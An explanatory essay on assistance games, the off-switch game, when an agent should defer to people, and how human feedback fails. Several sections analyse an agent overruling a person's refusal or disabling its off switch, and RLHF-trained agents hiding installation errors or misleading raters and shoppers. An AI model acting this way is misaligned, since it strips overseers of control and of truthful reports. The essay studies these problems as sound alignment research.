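# Value questions that humans cannot answer reliably, and the limits of deference by asking

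## How an agent learns what people want by asking

A value question is about which outcome, plan or world is better. Whether a hotel has a room available on Friday is a factual question, but whether the room is worth its price to a particular traveler is a value question. An AI system that books her travel has to settle it somehow, and one way is to ask her. Much work on AI safety builds on the idea that a system which is unsure what people want will do better by asking them, and will therefore leave them in charge. How well this works depends on how much can be learned from people's answers about what they value, which for some questions is very little.

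AI researchers call anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them an "agent". Most of the agents they have built pursue a fixed objective. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and the agent looks for the actions that score highest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model, and in *If We Succeed* (2022) he argues that it fails outside laboratories and board games because nobody can write down completely and correctly what people want.

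In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell pointed out that an image classifier with 20,000 categories can mistake any one for any other, which makes about 400 million kinds of error. These errors range from trivial to grave, but no one has written down how bad each one is, and engineers have typically treated them all as equally bad. Russell would prefer a classifier that asks its user when this is unclear, for example whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking an apple for an orange.

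That classifier is a small case of a more general design, in which the agent's only aim is to maximise a person's utility (a number for how good things are for her), but it does not know what that utility is. It starts from a prior, the probabilities it gives to the different possibilities before it hears from her, and revises them as evidence comes in. Russell counts almost everything people do as evidence, including their choices, requests, the permissions they give and their failure to act. Researchers call this interaction an assistance game, in which the person knows the reward function, the agent does not, and both are scored by it.

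An agent that is uncertain about its objective behaves differently from the standard model only because it can get more evidence while it is running. If it could never reduce its uncertainty, it could simply act on the average of the possible objectives, as Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and the uncertainty would make no difference. A person's answer to a direct question looks like the best evidence available.

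Work on assistance games is still largely theoretical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to play such a game over many rounds. In the long run, the methods guarantee about 63 per cent of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. In this model, the person knows her own preference in every round, and the assistant sees only what she does. Most of the theory makes the same assumption, although Russell also mentions versions in which people do not know their own preferences.

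### Good's theorem

The case for asking rests on a result about information in general, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets it out roughly as follows. An agent has several options, f, and a probability for each way the world might be. It can choose an option now. Or it can first hear an answer, E, update its probabilities on that answer, and choose afterwards. If the answer is free and the agent is sure to update correctly, then

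Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

EU(f) stands for the expected utility of an option, which is its utility in each possible state of the world, weighted by how probable that state is. The right side is the highest expected utility the agent can get by choosing with its current beliefs. The left side is the expected utility of choosing whichever option looks best after each possible answer, averaged over the answers and weighted by how likely each one is. The inequality means that free information never lowers expected utility. The difference between the two sides is the value of information, or how much better the agent expects its decision to be if it hears the answer first.

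The proof relies on today's best-looking option still being available after the answer. An agent that took that option whatever the answer was would get, on average, today's expected utility. Choosing the best option after each answer cannot do worse than that on average. It does better only if some possible answer would change the decision, so a question that could not change it has no value.

Information is free in this sense only if it comes without charge and hearing it changes neither the options on offer nor the utilities. A proposal to book a grand hotel might change the traveller's utilities by giving them a taste for grand hotels. Neth sets that complication aside and questions two other conditions, that the agent simply averages over outcomes and that it updates exactly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases will sometimes prefer not to know, since evidence can mislead.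 Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of updating badly, and it will then sometimes do better to refuse free information.

The second worry seems small for most everyday decisions. A one-in-a-thousand chance of updating badly lowers the expected value by at most a thousandth of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The worry matters when the answer was worth little to begin with, or when the worst outcome is very bad.

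### The off-switch game

Good's theorem covers an agent that learns from an answer but still chooses the action itself. People who want to stay in control of a machine usually want the agent to go further and defer, meaning that it proposes an action and then does whatever the person answers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent has reason to defer.

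An agent with a fixed objective generally cannot achieve that objective once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" models an agent that instead pursues a person's utility, without knowing what that utility is. The agent moves first. It can act at once, which gives the person some utility U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, for U, or switch the agent off, for 0. The switch stands for any way a person can stop the agent before it acts.

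Suppose the person never errs, so she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that proposing and waiting is then at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad, because her decision lets the agent carry out a good action and avoid a harmful one. This holds even for an agent that is highly confident in its plan.

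Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking, in an example that Neth retells. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive room. Rob has a uniform prior over what the room would be worth to her, with every value from -40 to 60 equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of that range, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the booking, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the room is then worth 30 to her on average. She has a 40 per cent chance of refusing, in which case she gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

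The extra 8 comes entirely from the refusals. In the four cases out of ten where Alice would dislike the room, it is worth -20 to her on average, so not booking it adds 0.4 × 20 = 8. Because her answer is reliable, Rob would act the same way here whether deferring to it or only learning from it. After a refusal, Rob would expect the room to be worth -20 to her and would not book it even if free to.

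The gain from asking depends on how unsure Rob is. With a prior from -10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, though the nuisance of one more message to Alice could easily outweigh half a point. With a prior from 5 to 90, there is nothing to gain. An agent that has learned all it expects to learn from people no longer has this reason to defer, a problem known as fully updated deference. A designer could make the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the agent produces for its user, even though it strengthens the incentive to wait.

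The gain depends just as much on whether Alice's decision reflects what the room is worth to her. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 5, half as much as booking without asking.

### People who make mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between the unerring Alice and the coin, and an agent needs some assumption about where. That assumption is its error model: its account of how a person's answers depart from what she values. The usual choice is to treat her as noisily rational, which means that her mistakes are random and grow rarer as more is at stake. In the off-switch game, the probability that such a person lets an action go ahead is

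1 / (1 + exp(-U/β))

where beta (β) measures how error-prone she is. At beta = 0 she makes no mistakes, and as beta grows very large her answers become random. With beta at 10, she would wrongly turn down a room worth 10 to her about 27 times in 100, and a room worth 60 only about once in 400. (Some papers turn the parameter upside down, among them Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where a large beta means few mistakes.)

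Deferring to such a person can be worse than acting without asking or switching off. The model also makes favourable assumptions about human error. Errors only push answers towards chance, so enough answers to the same question will average them out, and they are rarest where they would do the most damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call this a very simple kind of suboptimality.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most widespread practical method of learning from people's answers, commonly relies on the same assumption. Developers train a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs, which Russell described to CNN (2023) as saying "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" to the machine. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward function that makes those picks likely, usually by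 substituting the difference in reward between the two replies for U in the formula above. Finally, they train the model to produce replies that score well.

RLHF differs from the hotel example, where Rob can ask Alice when he is unsure how to act. A model trained with RLHF relies on a reward function fitted to answers that other people gave earlier about other cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the method as optimising for human approval, which they call an imperfect proxy because it tends to neglect the later effects of individual decisions. Both approaches still depend on the answers containing some information about what is good for people.

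### How answers fail

Russell told the Future of Life Institute that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, "but it's not ground truth". In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he named two major challenges for the approach: people's behaviour is far from rational, and their preferences change. An agent's designer has reason to distinguish more kinds of problem than these two, because they need different remedies.

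Sometimes the person cannot see the outcome. A rater who gives medical advice a thumbs-up can see whether it is fluent and kind, but not how it affects a patient who follows it for six months.

Sometimes the person an agent asks cannot understand its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car may well be driving badly, but the toddler could hardly tell what was wrong, and it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. An adult who has to approve ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code may be in much the same position.

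A person may also have no settled preference to report. Most people have never considered whether it is worse for a computer to mistake a dog for a cat or an apple for an orange. If asked, they will answer, but they may make up the answer on the spot.

Other people do have a preference but depart from it in systematic ways. As Russell observes, a machine that treated every move as a considered choice might conclude that a chess player who overlooked a forced loss wanted to lose. Players who look only a few moves ahead keep making mistakes in the same sorts of position, so watching more of their games does not correct the machine's error.

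Finally, something may have influenced the person's answer, possibly the agent itself. Russell warns that a machine could gradually mould a person's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. If Rob books Alice into expensive hotels for a year, she will sincerely approve of the next one, partly because of his earlier bookings.

A single plan can raise all of these problems at once. Neth discusses Russell's example of a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange as a side effect. Neth worries that an agent confident in the plan, and doubtful of people's answers, would carry it out without asking. If the agent did ask, the decision would formally resemble the hotel booking, a yes or no to an action whose worth to people is uncertain. But Alice has slept in hotels, and she can cancel the room. Nobody has lived under an orange sky, few people could check the atmospheric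 chemistry, and most would be forming a view for the first time, probably from pictures and a description supplied by the agent. A yes might reflect how people would feel after forty years under that sky, or how much the pictures looked like a sunset. The off-switch game cannot represent this difference, because the person who never errs already knows what U is.

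## Working out whether to ask, obey or act when answers may be wrong

Suppose Alice does sometimes err. She turns down a hotel room that she would have loved, or approves one that she will hate. Whether Rob should still leave the decision to her depends on how often this happens and on what her mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a plan is good for her, G her average gain if it is, L her average loss if it is not, and e the probability that her answer is wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0, as before. Acting without asking is worth

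pG - (1-p)L

If Rob defers, the plan goes ahead when it is good and Alice rightly approves it, and also when it is bad and she wrongly approves it. Deferring is therefore worth

p(1-e)G - (1-p)eL

and it beats acting only if

e < (1-p)L / (pG + (1-p)L)

The numerator is the harm that Alice's refusals would prevent if she never erred. The denominator is that harm plus pG, the benefit she would forgo if she refused every good plan. Rob can tolerate many mistakes when there is much harm to prevent and little benefit to lose.

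The highest error rate at which Rob should still defer to Alice differs greatly between the two versions of the hotel example. "Unsure Rob" has a prior that runs from -40 to 60, so p is 0.6, G is 30 and L is 20. His limit is 8/26, or about 31 per cent, so he should defer to Alice even if she gets a quarter of her answers wrong. "Confident Rob" has a prior that runs from -10 to 90, so p is 0.9, G is 45 and L is 5. His limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, the figure that Neth gives. If Alice misjudges even one room in fifty, confident Rob expects to serve her better by booking without asking.

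When G and L are equal, the limit is 1-p, Rob's own chance of being wrong, so whoever errs less should decide. If Rob is 99 per cent sure of his plan, he should defer only to someone who errs less than one time in a hundred. Unequal stakes can change this limit a great deal. If the plan's failure would do fifty times as much harm as its success would do good, Rob should, at the same confidence, defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

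All this assumes that Rob would otherwise act. If the plan has a negative expected value, he would otherwise do nothing, and deferring beats that only if e is below pG / (pG + (1-p)L). In either case, the limit on e is at most one half, which it reaches when the plan's expected value is zero.

A single error rate also lumps together two mistakes with different costs. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, keep them apart. They treat a person who errs as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed, and they work out the value of deferring for any beliefs the agent might have. It depends on five numbers: p, G, L, the chance that the person refuses a good plan and the chance that she approves a bad one. (Their main theorem as printed has a wrong subscript in the formula for deferring. The last line of its proof is correct.)

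Confident Rob would have booked anyway, so Alice does no harm by approving a bad room. If she never refused a good one, he would lose nothing by deferring to her, even if she approved nearly all the bad ones. Her wrong refusals do the harm, each losing 45 on average. For an agent inclined to hold back, wrong approvals do the harm instead, so a person who approves everything is dangerous. Before trusting a human reviewer's error rate, a designer should find out which kind of error it counts and what the agent would have done without a reviewer.

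### Hearing an answer without obeying it

If Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, slightly above confident Rob's limit, she refuses 116 out of 1,000 such proposals. She would have disliked 98 of those rooms and liked the other 18. If Rob booked all 116 anyway, she would lose 98 × 5 = 490 on the bad ones and gain 18 × 45 = 810 on the good ones. So if Rob is still free to choose after hearing her refusal, he will book the room.

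Her refusal raised the probability that she would dislike the room from 10 per cent to about 84 per cent, but it could not change his decision, so it was worth nothing to him. The table compares a Rob who defers with one who learns from the answer and then chooses. For comparison, booking outright is worth 40 to confident Rob and 10 to unsure Rob.

| Share of Alice's answers that are wrong | Confident Rob, deferring | Confident Rob, learning | Unsure Rob, deferring | Unsure Rob, learning |
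|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 1% | 40.1 | 40.1 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 2% | 39.7 | 40 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 40 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 40 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 5 | 10 |

Below the limit, learning and deferring are the same policy, because Rob would do what Alice says even if he were free to choose. Above it, deferring keeps getting worse, while learning is never worth less than booking outright.

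Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their result exactly analogous to Good's theorem that free information never hurts. Neth shows that the analogy breaks down because deferring removes an option that the theorem requires to stay open. Once Alice has refused the room, Rob can no longer book it. He may want that option, but only if Alice sometimes errs.

Good's theorem can be extended to unclear answers. Rob might hear Alice over a bad phone line and know only that her answer sounded like a yes. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to this kind of evidence. It represents the evidence by how much more likely the sound would be if one hypothesis were true than if another were. An unclear answer is still worth waiting for if Rob only has to learn from it, but he may have good reason not to obey it.

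When Alice's answer has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, it carries no information. If Rob is confident but has to obey it, he produces a value of 20 instead of 40. He loses nothing if he keeps the choice, but then he ignores Alice, and her off switch has no effect. Asking her has not settled who should decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related worry about their own model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the agent might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

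### How much depends on the prior

Perhaps Rob does right by Alice when he overrules her, if she is often wrong and he has good grounds for confidence. Neth considers this objection and partly agrees. If Rob has a reasonable prior, he reasons well when he discounts a doubtful refusal, and an onlooker would agree. But the same reasoning can look terrible if his prior is strange.

Suppose Alice errs 5 per cent of the time. Rob obeys her if he is unsure what she wants, but if he is confident, he expects to do better by booking the room without asking. Only Rob's prior needs to differ between the two cases, and somebody had to choose that prior or design the process that produced it. Neth argues that a correct prior over what people want is presumably as hard to specify as what they want. Once answers can mislead, designers have to get that prior right, so building an agent that defers doesn't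 spare them the difficulty it seemed to.

Even if Alice is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, deferring to her can be a mistake, because for any error rate above zero there is a prior confident enough to make it one. Neth also doesn't think that designers can simply build agents that ignore the possibility of misleading answers. People lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves, and an agent needs to know this to do well at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Making the agent artificially unsure makes it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from.

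The comparison between priors and goals seems a little too pessimistic for ordinary decisions. Unlike a fixed reward function, a prior gets revised, so after a few dozen hotel stays Rob's first guesses about Alice should hardly matter. The prior also needs only to put him on the right side of the limit. Neth's point is stronger for plans that people can try only once. Rob will have no earlier cases of orange skies to learn from when he proposes his climate plan, so his decision will depend almost entirely on his prior.

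For such a plan, much depends on the limit L. If Rob takes seriously the possibility that an orange sky would be a disaster, L rises and he should defer even to fairly unreliable people. Rob is dangerous if his prior gives the disaster almost no weight. Neth adds that designers should not be much reassured if such failures are rare, since a single one may be irreversible, and that misleading answers are common enough to make these failures a real prospect.

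### Mistakes that grow rarer as more is at stake

So far Alice has been equally likely to err about a wonderful room and a mediocre one. The noisily rational model is kinder to her, because it puts most of her mistakes where they cost little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the consequences for an agent whose beliefs about U, the plan's value to the person, follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Compared with the best the agent could do alone, deferring gains

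σ² × S - |μ| × C

where C is the probability that the person overrules what the agent would otherwise have done, and S is the average rate at which her probability of approving rises with U. The subtracted part, |μ| × C, is what overruling would cost if it happened at random, as when lightning strikes the machine. The part with S is what the agent gains because her decisions follow the plan's value at least to some extent.

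If the plan's expected value is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer acting to doing nothing, so it would lose nothing by being overruled at random, and it gains from any tendency the person has to approve better plans more often. Deferring therefore stays optimal however error-prone a noisily rational person is, though it only ties with the alternatives if her answers are completely random. This is also why the simple error limit reaches one half when the expected value is zero. By contrast, an agent that is certain of U (σ = 0) loses something by deferring unless the person never errs.

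The value of deferring depends on which mistakes Alice makes as well as how often she makes them. When confident Rob defers to a noisily rational Alice with beta at 10, she gives the wrong answer about 10.7 per cent of the time, almost nine times his limit of 1.2 per cent. Yet deferring to her is worth about 39.5, only half a point less than booking. If she made the same number of mistakes without regard to the stakes, deferring would be worth about 36.1. If she made them by rejecting the very best rooms, perhaps because they were unlike anything she had stayed in before, it would be worth about 31.4, roughly a fifth less than booking.

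Wängberg and colleagues regard both the bell curve and the noisily rational person as typically unrealistic. The second assumption has some plausibility for everyday choices, because a large difference in value is usually easy to notice and people take more care over a house than over a sandwich. The formula for a noisily rational person depends on U divided by beta, so higher stakes make errors rarer if beta stays constant. But for hard value questions, beta may well grow too. Most people can say reliably which of two cafés they prefer, but they are much less reliable about whether to emigrate, even though far more depends on it. If beta grows in proportion to the stakes, the error rate stays the same, and if it grows faster, errors become more common as the stakes rise.

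People's answers about the orange sky could be even less useful. If their approval depends only on the pictures that Rob shows them and not on what life under that sky would be like, then S is zero and only the loss from random overruling remains. If the plans that would be best for people also look the most alarming, S could be negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to people is then worse than deciding without them, whatever the agent's uncertainty. A designer therefore needs at least a separate estimate of beta for each kind of question, not just for each person, and some questions will need a different model of error altogether.

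### When an agent would rather not hear the answer

An agent that learns from answers without having to obey them avoids these losses, as long as it prefers to receive the answers. Three kinds of agent sometimes prefer not to receive them.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory of preferences that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain it in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* with a lottery of 100 tickets. An option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function of that improvement's probability. Their main example squares the probability, so an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only a quarter.

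The agent can take $1,000 for sure or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If the agent's utility is the number of dollars, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about 990, so the agent prefers the sure money. Someone then offers to reveal, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble becomes worth about 1,650 and the agent will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to taking the gamble, which the agent currently ranks below the sure money, so it declines. On Buchak's diagnosis, the benefits of information always make up for the risk of being misled if an agent maximises expected utility, but they may not if it cares more about safety.

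Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that free evidence keeps its value if the agent is certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. In the lottery, one such plan is to take the sure money whatever the answer is. A designer who wants a cautious agent that still asks questions could therefore have it decide how it will respond to each possible answer before hearing any.

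Agents without exact probabilities can also refuse free information. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) imagine ten black and ten white marbles divided in unknown proportions between two urns of ten. A fair coin picks the urn. A bet wins 3 if the marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent knows which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is one half and the bet is worth 1. Once it knows which urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because it doesn't know what that urn contains. An agent that judges options by their lowest expected value will then turn the bet down, so it would pay anything up to 1 beforehand not to be told. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only when some other option is better on every probability the agent considers possible. Under this rule, the agent may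 pay not to be told but is never required to.

Designers may have a safety reason to build agents of this sort. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. It argues that an agent's preferences must leave some options unranked if the agent is never to block a shutdown that people want or cause one that they don't. If so, Good's theorem may not hold for the agents that are safest to switch off.

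The remaining reason to refuse is doubt about one's own reasoning. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. If she sees the first toss land heads, she should think the second is two-thirds likely to land heads and take a modest bet with an expected value of a third of a dollar. But she suspects that she might overreact and take a reckless bet, which wins $2 or loses $10 and has an expected value of -$2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is above one in seven, she does better not to look. The same reasoning supports blind grading, where a teacher avoids seeing names because they might influence the grades too much. An agent that tends to overreact to emphatic answers would have a similar reason not to ask, although it would do better to fix how it updates.

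### When to let someone else decide

The error limit covers one decision with two possible answers. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) asks when a person should let someone else make all their decisions, as if by power of attorney. It assumes that this other person, the "expert", has a probability for every possibility and picks whatever those probabilities recommend.

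It might seem enough to adopt an expert's opinions as soon as one learns what they are. This rule fails for an expert who is not certain of being the expert, because anyone who knows that she is knows something she does not. Other philosophers had therefore proposed adopting the opinions she would have if she learned this too. Dorst and colleagues show that their rule is far too weak. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20 per cent. The amended rule still counts her as someone to defer to. Yet if she places an even-money bet of one dollar, she will pick the losing side every time. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would expect to break even by betting alone and is certain to lose a dollar by letting her choose. (An agent that only learned from her could bet the other way and always win.)

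The condition they propose instead is called Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

If Rob learns only that her estimate of X is at least t, his own estimate should also be at least t. The condition covers every quantity, including minus X, so if he learns only that her estimate is at most t, his should be at most t too. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust holds exactly when, for every decision, letting the expert decide is at least as good in expectation as deciding oneself.

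The error limit is this condition applied to a single quantity, X, and a single number, t. Let X be what the room is worth to Alice and let t be zero, so a refusal means she puts its worth below zero. Total Trust then requires that, after she refuses, Rob does not expect the room to be worth more than zero to her. When she errs 2 per cent of the time, confident Rob still expects a refused room to be worth about 2.8, so he should not leave the decision to her. The algebra gives the same limit of 1.2 per cent. This suggests that a designer can check whether the agent would still expect a gain from going ahead after a refusal. If it would, then by its own estimate it loses value by deferring.

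An expert can doubt herself and still meet the condition of Total Trust. Suppose she gives 90 per cent to one possibility when it is true and 80 per cent to the other when that is true. Someone who began at 50-50 should let her decide, since she is closer to the truth either way. She also doesn't have to be good at everything. People defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas, and Dorst and colleagues define a version of the condition for a single question. They show that an expert who meets this version can even be somewhat overconfident. Suppose a forecaster faces four equally likely situations. She is certain of rain in one, where it does rain, and certain of dry weather in another, where it stays dry. In the other two she puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, and it rains in one of them. She should have said 50 per cent, but someone with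 no other information should still let her make any decision that depends only on rain.

Dorst and colleagues prove that one should leave a single question to an expert only if the condition holds for that question. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the condition is also sufficient. They also prove that, for any single quantity, the condition holds exactly when one expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

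All of these results assume that X has a true value, which the person's estimate may be close to or far from. This is a fair assumption for Alice and her hotels, and Rob can learn how reliable she is by comparing what she approved with how she felt after each stay. Nobody can compile such a record for orange skies, so an error rate would have to come from evidence about whether people can judge such a plan at all.

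## Checking whether people can judge the plan or outcome in question

Alice can judge a hotel room because she will sleep in it. But people who review an AI agent's work often cannot see what happened, or cannot judge what they see. A designer needs to know which problem a reviewer has, because showing more information helps with the first but does little for the second.

### Rating how things look

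RLHF usually assumes that raters see the outcomes they compare. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of those outcomes. In its model, the agent sees everything, but the rater sees only a record, such as a log file. She estimates how likely it is that each possible course of events produced the log, and values the log at the average value of those possibilities, weighted by their likelihood. When she compares two logs, she tends to prefer the one with the higher average, but sometimes makes mistakes.

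The developers assume that she saw everything and fit a reward function to her choices. Even with unlimited comparisons, that function scores each outcome by how good its log looks to her, so an agent trained on it learns to produce good-looking logs.

The main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which always works. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card, but this may fail. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation does not appear in the log. The table gives the value of each outcome when the rater slightly dislikes hidden failures. Her suspicion, s, is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

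| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True value | What the log looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stopped | Drivers installed | 1 | 1 - 6s |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers installed, CUDA error | -4 | -4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | -5 | 1 - 6s |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but the rater will prefer it to an honest failure whenever 1 - 6s is above -4, where s is the probability she assigns to silence meaning a hidden failure. She would have to put s above five sixths, or about 83 per cent, to prefer the honest failure. This threshold would be lower if she minded hidden failures more. In general it is 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra harm of hiding a failure. In the table r is 1, and if r were 20, the threshold would be 20 per cent.

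Suppose that CUDA installs correctly half the time and that the rater's suspicion is also one half. Trying the installation with error messages on is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (-4) = 3.5, and it looks worth the same to the rater. Trying it with the messages off is worth only 3 but looks worth 4.5, so training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best possible behaviour, its work looks better to the rater and she overestimates it by more on average. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

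More suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten and the rater's suspicion is 90 per cent. The agent would then do best to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But the rater would value a log that mentions only the drivers at -4.4, because she reads it as a cover-up. Trying the installation openly is worth -2.5 on average, and she values it correctly, so the trained agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it is hiding nothing. This is called overjustification, where the agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work by doing worse work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

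They also prove that if each outcome always produces the same log, an agent that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these two faults, compared with an agent that is best but doesn't look it. The amount by which work looks better than it is equals the rater's average overestimation minus her average underestimation. The first agent looks better than the second but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the first. The rater must therefore overestimate the first agent's work more on average, underestimate it less, or both.

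Collecting more ratings cannot fix this, since the proof already assumes an unlimited number. A rater who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it would get the averages right, but she could then judge the agent without looking at any logs.

### What stays hidden even when beliefs are known

A designer might try to correct for what the rater cannot see. If the designer knew the rater's beliefs exactly, they could look for values that, combined with those beliefs, would produce the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this works in some cases but cannot work in others.

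It fails in the software example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off. Suppose that when the rater sees CUDA installed, she thinks the messages were equally likely to have been on or off. Her choices reveal only the average of what the two outcomes are worth to her. Both are worth 11, but she would give the same answers if success with the messages off were worth 21 and success with them on were worth 1. An agent that settled on the second pair of values would turn the messages off, and no further comparison of logs could show that it was mistaken.

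The general result says which mistakes about her values can survive. Let G′(x) be the error in the value that the agent gives to outcome x, and let B(x | o) be the probability the rater gives to that outcome when she sees log o. Apart from adding the same constant to everything, which changes no decision, an error is undetectable exactly when a reward function of the assumed kind could produce it and

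Σ B(x | o) × G′(x) = 0 for every log o

Whatever she sees, the errors cancel out under her beliefs about what happened. Lang and colleagues call the set of such errors the ambiguity. In a second example, about installing a different package, they show that there is no ambiguity, so her choices do determine her values.

They also ran four small simulations, and ordinary training went wrong in all of them. When they gave the training method the rater's true beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of the four. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth simulation, the method still learned to hide errors.

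In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors about her values, but people do not have beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Changing the log may be easier than working out her beliefs. If the log listed every command the agent ran, the rater could tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop, and both problems in this example would disappear. A designer can look for gaps in the log before collecting ratings by listing outcomes that differ in value but would look the same to a rater.

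### Ratings before and after the outcome is known

Shopping advice has a similar gap, because a customer usually rates the advice before the product arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a chatbot that helps people choose products. They trained one on ratings given right after the conversation. For the other, the rater first saw a simulation of what would happen after the customer decided. A larger language model played the customer during training, but 200 real people then tested the trained chatbots.

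Each of these people had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Satisfaction with the version trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and 64 per cent regretted their purchase. With the other version, satisfaction barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and 23 per cent regretted their purchase.

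The first ratings, 3.74 and 3.69, should worry a designer because they are practically the same. On a scale where buying nothing counts as 0 and buying the wrong thing as -1, customers of the first chatbot averaged -0.16 and customers of the second 0.43. On average, the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing, but their immediate ratings did not reflect this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common in a shopping test.

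The simulated outcomes helped because they did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer. A chatbot that promises 8K resolution can raise a customer's hopes, but it cannot change the results of a separate simulation. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, but if it left out an important consequence, the rater would presumably still miss it.

### When people see the work and cannot judge it

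More information does not help someone who cannot use it in the time available. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this using models that are now very old and have about seven billion parameters each.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering such questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each person had the passage, the argument and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

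After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on the reading questions and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on the programs. The reading figures are for a model trained on a reward that imitated human judgements of similar arguments. A reward based on general chatbot preferences gave a nearly identical rise.

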